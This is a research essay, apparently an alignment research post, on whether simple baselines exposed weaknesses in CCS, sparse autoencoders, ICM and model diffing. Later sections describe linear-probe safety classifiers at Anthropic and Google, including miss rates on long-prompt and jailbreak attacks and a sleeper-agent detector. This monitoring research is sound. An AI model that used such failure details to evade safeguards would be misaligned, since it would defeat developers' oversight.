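Most of these intervals depend on which events count as the start and end. Burns and colleagues had already reported the PCA scores in their CCS paper, so the five months before Emmons's post were the time it took someone to draw attention to them. For SAEs, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites both an interim report from 2022 and the September 2023 paper, and the interval is at least two years if counted from the report.

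Jiang and colleagues published an early version of their work on model diffing, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), four months before the paper. The SAE beat the paper's own two language-model baselines, so the important comparison was with the stronger pipeline Kempf and colleagues built later. ICM is the simplest case. Wen and colleagues submitted their paper on 11 June 2025, and *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* appeared 226 days later, on 23 January 2026.

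Four cases like these can't show that verdicts are usually fast, because a method enters the table only after someone has published a comparison. Suppose ten methods appear in the same month. Four of them lose to a baseline after 5, 6, 7 and 16 months, and two years later nobody has tested the other six. The four that lost were tested after 8.5 months on average, but most of the ten have gone untested for more than two years. Slow cases are also less memorable. One example is Hewitt and Liang's random-label test for probes, which came three years after Alain and Bengio's paper.

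The table also includes only methods that lost to baselines, which may make baselines look more decisive than they are. It would leave out any method that researchers abandoned because of a proof or because nobody could get it to run. The four cases aren't independent either, so some of the speed may reflect the habits of a few people. Fabien Roger ran the random-probe test on CCS and co-wrote the comparison with ICM, and Neel Nanda took part in both the DeepMind work on SAE probes and the comparison of diffing pipelines.

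### What changed minds about CCS

CCS was well received at first. According to a January 2024 review on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!"

In another LessWrong review, from January 2025, the reviewer says Emmons's post about PCA was the main post that made them less excited about CCS. They had hoped that researchers could find a concept precisely by writing its properties into a loss function, much as a mathematician defines an object by axioms. CCS was the best example of this idea, but PCA recovered nearly all of its performance without such a loss.

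This is unusually direct testimony that a baseline changed someone's mind, but the reviewer was assessing that very post, twenty months after it appeared, so it would naturally come to mind first. Their inference is also weaker than it looks. The variance that PCA maximises is already higher when scores are confident and opposed, so PCA's success doesn't show that building those properties into a method is useless. The reviewer had noticed the similarity, admitted to being a little confused about what to make of it, and suggested that the loss might matter more for concepts with a different structure.

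The January 2024 review orders the evidence differently. Its main objection is that CCS does not reliably find a robust truth direction and may pick up other prominent features. It cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann suggesting that normalisation doesn't always remove the difference between the positive and negative answer words. It then mentions the success of other unsupervised methods in support of Emmons's argument about contrast pairs. The reviewer had not had time to work through the theoretical proof and counted it only as further evidence if correct. They no longer found basic CCS particularly promising, but rated the work highly and encouraged more research.

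Baselines mattered less to Farquhar and colleagues, who wrote the proof. They had found CCS exciting and were keen to apply it. By December 2023, a poll of five of the six researchers put the probability that CCS would *not* directly help with alignment strategies above 95%. They were less sure about unsupervised consistency-based methods in general, giving a 70% probability that those would not directly help either. Their stated reason for doubting CCS was that it seems to find the most prominent feature instead of knowledge. They concluded this mainly from the experiments with distracting words and opinions, and the proof showed why the loss couldn't prevent the problem. The comparison with PCA was the last of the paper's five experiments.

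The PCA comparison came seven months before the proof, but it supported a much narrower conclusion. Emmons was enthusiastic about contrast pairs and wrote that anyone building on the work should start by running PCA on them. A researcher could accept his argument, drop the CCS loss and keep using contrast pairs to look for truth. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments undermined that plan, because PCA also picked up the distractors.

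In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate but did not affect logistic regression. This test used activations from the last layer of GPT-J, an open model that generates text. CCS was more robust with activations from eight layers earlier. Roger suggested that the last layer mainly keeps information needed to predict the next word, and that this information may have little to do with truth after an extra phrase. He also reported major bugs in the code that Burns and colleagues had released.

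Researchers can respond to faults of this kind by repairing a method instead of abandoning it. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang studied why CCS did badly on text-generating models and improved its performance on them. They also used statements joined by "and" to identify the true side without labels, an idea Burns and colleagues had only sketched.

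### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs. They would keep using SAEs as a tool and were "not committing to giving up" on them. For the time being, they planned to study model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, since investing that much made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability.

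The team described its own results on harmful requests as disheartening, but said they were not enough to justify the change. It also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning. The few positive results with clear comparisons mostly came from niche tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (a notation for search patterns in text), which seemed to the team like an easy concept for an SAE to capture.

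Nanda likewise said he changed his mind because of a combination of failed applications, known defects and a shortage of convincing successes. Besides absorption and missing concepts, the defects included low sensitivity, meaning that a latent stays inactive on many texts containing its concept. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight to give the result on harmful requests.

Baselines account for more of this list than it may seem. Without a linear probe for comparison, the team's detector built on 20 latents would have looked like a success on familiar kinds of request. The lack of convincing successes also depended partly on baselines. Smith and colleagues were looking for tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods, so an impressive application with no simpler method to compare it with would not have counted.

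The defects, by contrast, can be found without a baseline. Smith and colleagues suggest typing any sentence into Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE latents, and looking at which latents respond. Those latents often don't match a clear explanation. They also found a fault in the standard way of scoring interpretability, which averages over latents chosen at random. Suppose that in a dictionary of 10,000 latents, 100 make no sense and are each active on half of all tokens. The other 9,900 are easy to describe, and each is active on one token in a thousand. A random sample of latents will be about 99% interpretable. But an average token activates 50 of the meaningless latents and only about 10 of the others, so only about one in six active latents makes sense. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would bring the score down to match.

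The team couldn't tell from inspection how much such faults matter in practice, since a latent with a poor description might still help to build a good detector. Smith and colleagues cited the visible problems with SAEs as part of their reason for testing them on a practical task. Comparing SAEs with a baseline then helped settle the doubts raised by inspection.

Others changed their views less in response to the same evidence. Tom McGrath, who works on SAEs at Goodfire, replied that he was attached to the goal of interpretability rather than to a particular method. He remained excited about tools of this kind because he considers unsupervised learning the only way to learn something new. He thus rejected the idea that detecting a known concept is the right test, but didn't dispute the comparisons.

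### Failed reproduction, cost and ties

Failed reproduction is a serious alternative explanation for the verdict on ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues reported it in the same post as the baselines, and it alone would probably have put off many potential users. The baselines were better evidence of whether good labels required ICM's search, which the failed reproduction could not show.

Simple baselines also helped show which parts of ICM were worth keeping. The team listed five possible reasons for ICM's success and built simple algorithms from four of them, leaving out mutual predictability, ICM's central idea. Bootstrapping and logical consistency helped most. The team also suspected that ICM benefits from labelling easy questions before hard ones, so it tried reusing only the model's most confident predictions. This improved one round of bootstrapping on TruthfulQA but made little difference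 on the other datasets or after more rounds.

Researchers might accept several hours of computing if no other method produced comparable labels. Computing time became a decisive objection to ICM only once a faster method did about as well. Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with bootstrapping for this reason, so the baseline affected at least their next steps.

The verdict on model diffing was hardly negative. Kempf and colleagues recommended SAEs for details such as particular tokens and formatting, and language models for broader changes such as tone and length. They also suggested combining the two. A tie like this can reduce enthusiasm for a method, but it gives little reason to abandon it.

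The claim that baselines mainly decided the verdicts is therefore most convincing for SAEs as practical tools, where the change of priorities depended heavily on comparisons and involved no proof or failed reproduction. For CCS, the PCA result was the best evidence against the loss function, but the distractors and the proof did more to undermine the claim that CCS finds truth. For ICM, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the baselines from that of the failed reproduction.

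### How final the verdicts were

Research on consistency continued after the case against CCS. ICM, whose inventors include Collin Burns, the leader of the work on CCS, appeared eighteen months after the paper by Farquhar and colleagues and belongs to the family of methods they had been less certain about. CCS has since become a baseline. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with a new unsupervised probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability. The two performed about equally well, often close to a probe trained with labels. The team's explanation is that both push examples away from the boundary between the classes, as the confidence term in the CCS loss does. That fits the later finding that this term matters more than consistency. The loss therefore still has some use, even though there is no longer a special reason to think it finds truth.

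Researchers also kept using ICM. In January 2026, the same month as the baseline comparison, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to three sets of moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* to test whether base models already have some capacity for moral reasoning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, published that month, counts debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, as another way of maximising coherence. It argues that coherence helps by discouraging overfitting to a small set of labels. If that is right, the success of bootstrapping counts against ICM's compute-intensive procedure but supports the idea behind it.

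SAE research has been the most active. Five months after the DeepMind announcement, Nanda and Lewis Smith were supervising the project that became Jiang and colleagues' paper. The project compared models and also searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open chat model, for accidental associations. It found that mathematics problems in a particular format had taught the model to add the phrase "I hope it is correct". The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to remain valuable for this kind of exploratory use.

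Other researchers have continued to use SAEs and related methods to compare models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn a shared dictionary for two models, to look for differences between models with different architectures. In August 2026, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took published SAEs for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen language models and adapted them, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions, to versions of these models that also process images. As a control, it trained some SAEs from random starting values, which helps show how much the published SAEs contribute. Kempf and colleagues' comparison provides little evidence about such work, because their pipelines used only the models' outputs.

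People may keep using SAEs because the software and trained dictionaries are freely available, so continued research doesn't overturn the verdict on SAE probes or steering. To reverse it, SAEs would have to beat a well-tuned baseline on a task where they have so far lost. Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core faults.

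## Were the baselines missing at the start, and why?

The first papers on CCS, sparse autoencoders, ICM and SAE-based model diffing all included baselines, but three of the four left out the comparison that later counted most against the method. The exception was CCS, whose inventors ran that comparison, with PCA, but drew a different conclusion from it.

The first SAE paper here is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues. It is one of two papers from autumn 2023 that led to most of the later work.

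| Method | First paper | Comparisons in that paper | Comparisons that came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Burns and colleagues | The model's own answers; PCA and clustering on contrast pairs; logistic regression | Random probes |
| SAEs | Cunningham and colleagues | Single entries; random directions; PCA; independent component analysis | Logistic regression; prompting |
| ICM | Wen and colleagues | Prompts without examples; chat models; human and true labels; equally accurate noisy labels | Random labels; bootstrapping |
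| Model diffing | Jiang and colleagues | Two language-model pipelines | A stronger language-model pipeline |

### CCS: in print but little noticed

Burns and colleagues named four main methods in their experimental plan: the model's own answers, the same answers corrected for bias, CCS, and logistic regression as a ceiling. PCA appeared only near the end of their analysis, under the name Contrastive Representation Clustering and the heading "Truth is a salient feature". They wanted to show that a truth direction is easy to find. If the top principal component also captures it, the direction must be prominent in the model's activations. Both that inference and Emmons's, that the CCS loss adds little, are reasonable. Readers who welcomed the near-tie between PCA and CCS as a finding about language models had no particular reason to count it against CCS.

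PCA on differences was also already known. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, to find a direction for gender. They used ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and compared the result with PCA on random vectors. The CCS paper cites their work.

Burns and colleagues also ran a suitable control for the test that put absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions. They used the same kind of passage with correct answers and reported, in an easily missed footnote, that the models behaved in much the same way. They suggested that the passage with wrong answers may have lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy because it was unlike the model's usual input, not because the answers were wrong. The experiment may therefore show only that CCS copes with odd prompts, which is less than the team had hoped.

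### SAEs: baselines for a different question

Cunningham and colleagues were thorough by the standards of the field. To test whether an SAE's latents are easier to understand than other directions in a model, they scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four alternatives. The alternatives were single entries of the activation vector, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique for finding directions whose scores are statistically independent and far from a bell curve.

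The automatic scoring resembled the later test by Korznikov and colleagues, except that the score was the correlation between a latent's actual activity and the activity predicted from its description. Scores varied a lot. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

In the early layers, SAEs scored far higher than all four alternatives. Their advantage shrank in later layers until the SAE was only comparable to ICA by layer 4 and showed minimal improvement in the final layer. The team suggested that later features may be more complex and that the scoring procedure handles them poorly. ICA was also at a disadvantage. It converges slowly, so the team ran it on only about four million activations, while PCA got as much data as the SAEs.

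Their second experiment tested cause and effect. They took sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". They changed "Bob" to "Vanessa", recorded the strength of every latent on the altered sentence, and copied some of those strengths into the model as it processed the original. As with the error-preserving edits described earlier, the rest of the activation stayed the same. The fewer latents they need to copy to shift the model's predictions to those for the altered sentence, the more precisely the dictionary locates the behaviour.

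SAEs needed fewer and smaller edits than PCA. The comparison looks fair, since the team chose the best order of edits separately for each method. As an ablation, they also tested a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty, which did not have this advantage. But the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

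The founding work on SAEs included a null baseline, rival baselines and an ablation. None of them helps someone choose between an SAE and logistic regression for detecting harmful requests, or between an SAE and prompting for steering a model. The null baseline was also easier to beat than the later ones. Cunningham and colleagues took each score directly from a random direction, whereas two of the three baselines by Korznikov and colleagues had trained encoders. The third, which had a frozen encoder, is the closest counterpart to the 2023 null, and it also scored badly on interpretability.

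ICA's good results in layer 4 deserved more attention than they got. Nearly three years later, *ICA Lens* (2026) compared ICA with large published SAEs and smaller Matryoshka SAEs on several models. ICA was highly competitive with the SAEs at probing with a few directions, and consistently better than PCA. It recovered many of the same directions as the SAEs, and some that no single SAE latent captured well. The paper recommends ICA as a low-compute first look at a model, to help decide where an SAE is worth training, but not as a replacement for SAEs.

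Some tests on shared tasks also came before the famous negative results. In February 2024, five months after the first SAE paper, *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark for separating different facts about the same thing, such as a city's country and its language. It included PCA and an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on activations from Llama 2. SAEs were therefore tested before 2025, but on editing facts, and few practitioners would have taken the result as a verdict on detection or steering.

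### ICM: the missing random labels

The first version of the ICM paper, from June 2025, lists four baselines: prompts without examples, commercial chat models, human labels and true labels. A later version added the CCS scores. In the first version, Wen and colleagues also started their search from true, random and entirely wrong labels, and tried removing the rule against contradictions. They considered mutual predictability the most important part of the method, but did not test the method without it in that version.

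They did report one null baseline, which compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but randomly altered labels. If ICM gets 80% of the labels right, for example, both sets are 80% right. This baseline can't show how well a model would do with labels that are right only half the time, which is needed to measure how much a model gains from seeing any examples at all.

The ICM paper already contained everything needed for the random-label baseline. ICM's search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples because, the team explained, without any examples the model lacks the context to understand the task and does little better than chance. Prompting the model with those eight examples and skipping the search would have been roughly the baseline that Shrivastava and colleagues ran seven months later.

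Wen and colleagues supported this choice of starting point by citing *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which found that wrong labels in a prompt's examples often do little harm. Collin Burns worked on both CCS and ICM, and the CCS paper had mentioned the same finding in 2022, in its footnote about misleading prompts. The matter was not settled, though, and the footnote also cited a study called *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. By February 2026, Canavan and colleagues were using randomly labelled prompts as a routine baseline and crediting Min and colleagues for it.

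The baseline might have looked less impressive in 2025 because the original prompts contained a stray space. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed it, prompts without examples improved a little and prompts with random labels improved more.

### Too weak to be a real test

A paper can also include the right kind of baseline in a form that no careful practitioner would choose. For example, Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE for model diffing with two language-model pipelines, and Kempf and colleagues later built a pipeline that tied with the SAE. Another example is the classifier in Anthropic's work on biology-related misuse that took the maximum of each raw activation entry, although that work was a follow-up.

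ICM's floor is a borderline case. Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make its base models behave like assistants. Even so, without examples in the prompt, Llama models scored only about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, where guessing would give roughly 50%. A practitioner using a base model would normally include some examples.

### Why the important comparisons were missing or unread

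Emmons's explanation for CCS is that academic machine learning undervalues contributions like contrast pairs compared with new loss functions. Other researchers had repeatedly told him that CCS works because of its consistency loss, and had hardly ever mentioned the pairs. This is one person's impression of conversations, but it fits the paper's abstract, which describes a search for a direction with logical consistency properties and never uses the term "contrast pair". A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on incentives, is that the PCA result supported the team's thesis that truth is prominent, so they presented it as evidence for that thesis.

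For SAEs, the most convincing explanation is that researchers had not agreed on what they were meant to be useful for. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a model uses, and that earlier work mostly relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, which are easy to measure and optimise. Logistic regression needs a labelled concept, and if the aim is to list whatever concepts a model has, it isn't obvious which labels to use. But researchers could have chosen some, since linear probes dated from 2016 and the CCS paper had already run logistic regression on ten labelled datasets. The lack of an agreed task explains why people did not think of this comparison first, but it did not prevent them from making it.

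Negative results on SAEs seemed scarce partly because practical tests of any kind were rare. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results on practical tasks. In one, SAE latents were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography, and in the other, SAEs were worse than other methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Kantamneni and colleagues listed only three positive results, each a detailed study of one example with baselines of varying rigour, so successes did not greatly outnumber failures.

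Some negative results may have existed but reached few people. In 2025, a researcher commenting on the Google DeepMind team's announcement described work from 2023 in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. The group had found that linear probes classify very well but give poor directions for steering, whereas the difference in means does well at both. These results appeared only in a forum post and in one figure of *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues. A similar contrast between probes and the difference in means attracted much more attention when Wu, Arora and colleagues reported it in 2025.

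The commenter's group did not include SAEs, which were only just emerging, although Cunningham was working on them in the same programme. The first SAE paper lists MATS among its affiliations, so the two projects were close. The claim that the baseline results deserved more attention is a judgement in hindsight by someone who helped produce them.

Researchers probably also put more effort into their own method than into its rivals. Subhash and Josh nearly admitted this when they mentioned trying hard to find a strong baseline. Anthropic's pooling baseline fits a milder version, in which a team applies the procedure that suits its own method to both sides. ICA's smaller share of data in the 2023 comparison looks similar, but the team gave a practical reason for it and still reported the near-tie. None of these papers records how many hours went into each method, so we can only guess at the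 extent of the problem in alignment research.

This explanation fits ICM less well, because the important baselines were missing altogether. A better explanation is that the tasks looked hard. When a model without examples does no better than chance, reaching 77% on mathematics seems to require a powerful method. The team checked its surprising results for leaked labels but not for whether the tasks were easy. There was also little reason to expect much from simpler methods. A researcher who mentored follow-up work commented under the post by Wen and colleagues that he or she "didn't think simple methods could be that powerful" in such settings. The comment was about CCS matching a new ICM-based probe, so it is only indirect evidence about random labels, and it is again testimony.

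ICM also seemed to need little compute. The first version of the paper reported that labelling an example takes two to four runs of the model. A later version gives the same figures in iterations, each of which needs a run for every example labelled so far. With 128 examples, an iteration takes about 64 runs on average, so 2.5 iterations per example come to about 160 runs. Someone who believed the original figure would have had no strong reason to look for a method that needed less compute.

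### Is alignment unusual?

Such complaints are much older than the current interest in SAEs. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers that propose several changes at once without showing which caused the improvement. In one of their examples, a careful study of language modelling found that many gains credited to new architectures came from better tuning. A standard design from the 1990s beat its supposed successors when researchers tuned it equally well. Lipton and Steinhardt collected examples but did not estimate how common the problem was. Steinhardt later co-wrote the CCS paper, which may be one reason it included PCA at all.

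Two other studies give proportions. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as products and films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple techniques, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat those techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Six out of seven is 86%, but the results for the other 11 are unknown, so the share for all 18 could be anywhere from 33% to 94%. The causes they discuss include badly tuned baselines and the habit of comparing new neural methods mainly with other neural methods.

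*Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed machine learning methods for solving equations that describe fluids. These methods are meant to be faster than standard numerical software. A fair test compares them with an efficient standard solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. The review also found evidence that researchers under-report negative results.

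| Field | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 18 methods, 7 reproducible | Simple methods often beat 6 of the 7 |
| Fluid equations | 76 articles claiming an advantage | 60 used a weak baseline |
| Alignment | 4 first papers | 3 lacked the comparison that later counted most |

The sample in the alignment row again includes only methods that later did badly against a simple one, so the row does not give a rate. Finding out whether alignment is better or worse than other fields would require checking every paper that proposed a method in a given period.

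Weak baselines were common in both recommender systems and fluid equations, even though both fields have agreed tasks and the equations have reliable solutions to check against. An agreed task would therefore have made the right comparison for SAEs more obvious, but it wouldn't have ensured that anyone ran it well. Uneven tuning and a preference for good news are more plausible as general causes, because neither is peculiar to alignment. Within alignment, though, the evidence for them comes mostly from a few candid posts and comments. The papers themselves give firmer evidence for a more ordinary explanation: the CCS team read its PCA result as support for a different point, and the ICM team cited the finding about random labels without turning it into a baseline.

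## Would requiring baselines earlier have spared the research?

The claim that earlier baselines would have spared much research is about events that never happened, so nobody can test it directly. Its parts are easier to check. For any one method, it requires that:

1. researchers could have run the decisive comparison at the start;
2. the comparison would have given the same answer then as it did later;
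3. other researchers would have heeded the answer;
4. the people who dropped the method would have spent their time on something better;
5. the work they skipped would have left little of lasting use.

If any of the first three is false, an earlier comparison saves nothing. The last two determine how much it saves.

### Little to save with CCS and ICM

CCS does not meet the third condition. A rule requiring baselines would not have changed the paper, which already included PCA, and few readers paid attention to the near-tie. Even if everyone had noticed it, the result would have ended only the work on the loss, not the search for truth with contrast pairs.

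ICM meets the first two conditions fairly well, since its inventors already had what they needed to test random labels. But the baselines came within months, before many people had adopted the method. The two applications described earlier, to survey answers and moral questions, date from 2026. An earlier comparison would mainly have saved some computing time.

### SAEs in 2023

The claim matters most for SAEs, because so many people worked on them before anyone ran a serious comparison. Logistic regression and suitable labelled datasets existed in 2023, but SAEs for large models did not. The first papers studied small models, and Google released its collection for Gemma only in 2024. A comparison was therefore possible in autumn 2023, but on a much smaller scale than the later ones.

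An earlier comparison with baselines would probably have given the same result for detection, because later SAE designs were not significantly better at probing than those from October 2023. The result for steering is less clear, because prompting works only if a model follows instructions, and the small base models of 2023 hardly did. On those models, SAEs might have matched prompting, or beaten it and then lost to it on later models.

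The third condition is the most doubtful. Supporters could have replied that SAEs were young and would improve with scale, and in 2023 nobody could have shown otherwise. The 2025 comparisons were convincing partly because they used several generations of SAE designs, Google's SAEs for a capable model, and the published descriptions of latents that supplied the steering benchmark's concepts, all of which came out of the burst. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues did not treat any single negative result as decisive, so one early loss on a small model would probably have changed very little.

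For the fourth condition, we have some evidence of what SAE researchers do when they turn to something else. Four of the eight people who signed the DeepMind announcement later worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, as did Joshua Engels, a co-lead author of the 113-dataset study. That project informed a safeguard that Google now uses. This is a good outcome for one group, but other researchers might have moved to the next popular method.

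### How large was the SAE burst?

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a rough idea of how much research there was. They kept 138 of 194 candidate studies of SAEs in language processing. By the year of the version cited in the survey, 1 is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. The researchers warn against reading these counts as a growth curve, because a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025, and the search concentrated on 2024 onwards. The total probably misses many unpublished projects and informal posts.

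Even a complete count of papers would not measure wasted effort. The loss to logistic regression bears most directly on research into better SAEs, the kind of work the DeepMind team scaled back. Only 28 of the 138 studies are mainly about SAE design. Another 20 are about circuits and reasoning, where a probe is no substitute, and 12 are about speech or combinations of text with other media. The survey also covers critical tests of SAEs, which someone would have had to run anyway. Papers also differ in how much work they take. Applying a ready-made SAE to a new dataset might take a few weeks, while developing a new design can take many months of training runs.

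The 66 studies from 2026 suggest that many researchers carried on after the negative results of early 2025. Some had good reasons, since they used SAEs for discovery or other tasks that those results did not cover. Still, several lost comparisons in 2025 did not make researchers abandon the field, which is a reason to doubt that one in 2023 would have.

### What the bursts left behind

Contrast pairs, though not entirely new, were the most useful thing to come out of the work on CCS. The pairs behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, and the same generic questions worked across several base models and triggers. This matters because a developer who suspects a hidden trigger usually won't know what it is.

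The burst of SAE research produced large public collections of trained SAEs and a set of shared tests, the best known of which is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. One of its tests came from a failed attempt by Farrell and colleagues to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. Smith and colleagues had expected a similar benefit from their own project. Even if SAEs lost to the baseline, the task could still be used to measure whether later SAEs were improving.

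Another by-product is Kantamneni and colleagues' attention-pooled probe. The Gemini team later built its best probes on the same idea.

The most valuable lesson was that linear probes make good monitors that take little compute. But this does little to justify the burst of research, because the lesson came from the baseline. If someone had run logistic regression on harmful requests in 2023, developers might have learned it two years sooner.

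### Linear probes in production

AI companies want to detect dangerous requests without running a second large model on every conversation, and a probe costs almost nothing extra.

In 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested this on prompts about biological weapons. (Hoagy Cunningham had also led the first SAE paper.) A linear probe trained on activations averaged over the whole prompt did worse than every dedicated classifier they tried, including one that needed only about 0.6% of the main model's compute. Averaging diluted the signal, since the dangerous part of a long prompt may be only a few words.

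The remedy did not require retraining. The team applied the same kind of probe to each token, which gave a score *s*, and then kept a moving average:

average at token t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · (average at token t − 1)

The final score is the highest value this average reaches. Suppose two neighbouring tokens in a thousand score 0.9 and all the others score 0.1. The plain average is 0.10, but the moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.7. With this change, the probe performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model. The team had not yet tested it against attackers trying to fool the probe itself.

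The Gemini team ran into the same problem with requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of its test prompts hid the request in a huge amount of code, and its harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often several classifiers missed attacks. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | Overall error |
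|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 55.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The plain linear probe failed almost completely on long prompts. The version the team selected computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It also contains a small neural network, so it is not strictly a linear probe. The team describes its best probes as sometimes better than the prompted language models and sometimes comparable to them. These overall scores support only "comparable", since Flash has a lower error than any of the probes. Combining a probe with Flash worked best. The system used the probe's answer when the probe was confident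 and Flash's answer otherwise. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

Anthropic went further with a similar two-stage system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe screens every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system uses about an eighth as much compute as an earlier two-stage version without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, no tester found one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

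Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of harmless queries. The technical paper calls this month a "shadow deployment", which normally means running a system on real traffic without blocking anything. By July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 listed "real-time probes" among the safeguards it applies in production, but that passage doesn't specify whether the probes are linear.

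Probes might well have reached production without the burst of SAE research. The first-generation classifiers were expensive enough to justify looking for something cheaper, and linear probes were already well known.

### The case against a strict rule

A strict rule would stop work on any method that loses to a simpler one. The obvious objection is that young methods often lose to mature ones, and neural networks are the standard example. In the 1990s and 2000s, support vector machines and other methods with a cleaner theory matched or beat them on many common tasks, and much of the field lost interest. In 2012, a deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The training algorithm dated from the 1980s, but researchers now had far more labelled images and computing power. A strict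 rule could have ended this research long before it succeeded.

People often draw too strong a conclusion from this history. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, so a rule that judged each task separately would have kept some of the work going. Neural networks are also famous because they recovered. Methods that still lost after another ten years of work are much harder to remember, and nobody knows how many there were.

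Anthropic's first probe is a smaller example from within alignment. It performed worse than the smallest dedicated classifier, and a strict rule applied at that point would have ended the project. A moving average fixed most of the problem. The loss was worth investigating because the team could name a likely cause and test a remedy within the same study.

Smith and colleagues used a softer standard for SAEs. They hoped SAEs would beat the baseline, but would also have been encouraged if SAEs had come close while working in a substantially different way. That standard makes sense for research, because two methods with different weaknesses can be useful together. In Anthropic's system, for instance, the probe and the separate classifier catch different attacks, so using both works better than using either alone.

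### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these considerations trade off:

saving = p·h·(1 − u)·N − c − q·V

Here *p* is the chance that the test exposes an idle method, and *h* is the chance that researchers heed the result. *N* is the size of the burst in papers' worth of effort, and *u* is the share of that effort that has lasting use. *c* is the effort the test takes, and *q* is the chance that it leads researchers to drop a good method, whose value is *V*.

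Suppose p = 0.6, h = 0.5, u = 0.4, N = 100, c = 2, q = 0.05 and V = 200. The first term is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. Subtracting 2 for the test and 10 for the risk of dropping a good method leaves a saving of 6. If h, the chance of being heeded, is only 0.2, the first term falls to 7.2 and the rule loses 4.8.

These numbers are invented, so they can't establish whether a rule would have been worthwhile in 2023. But they show how easily a net benefit can become a net loss, or the reverse. With the other values as in the first case, a rule breaks even for a burst of about 67 papers, so a small burst like ICM's would not justify it.

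The second result is too pessimistic because it lowers *h* but not *q*. When fewer researchers heed a test, fewer will drop a good method because of it. If *q* is always a tenth of *h*, as in the original values of 0.05 and 0.5, then lowering *h* to 0.2 lowers *q* to 0.02, and the rule saves 7.2 − 2 − 4 = 1.2.

The formula also overstates the saving because it assumes that all the freed effort would have been useful elsewhere, which is the fourth condition. If only half would have been useful, the first term drops from 18 to 9, and the original saving of 6 becomes a loss of 3.

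### What to require, and when

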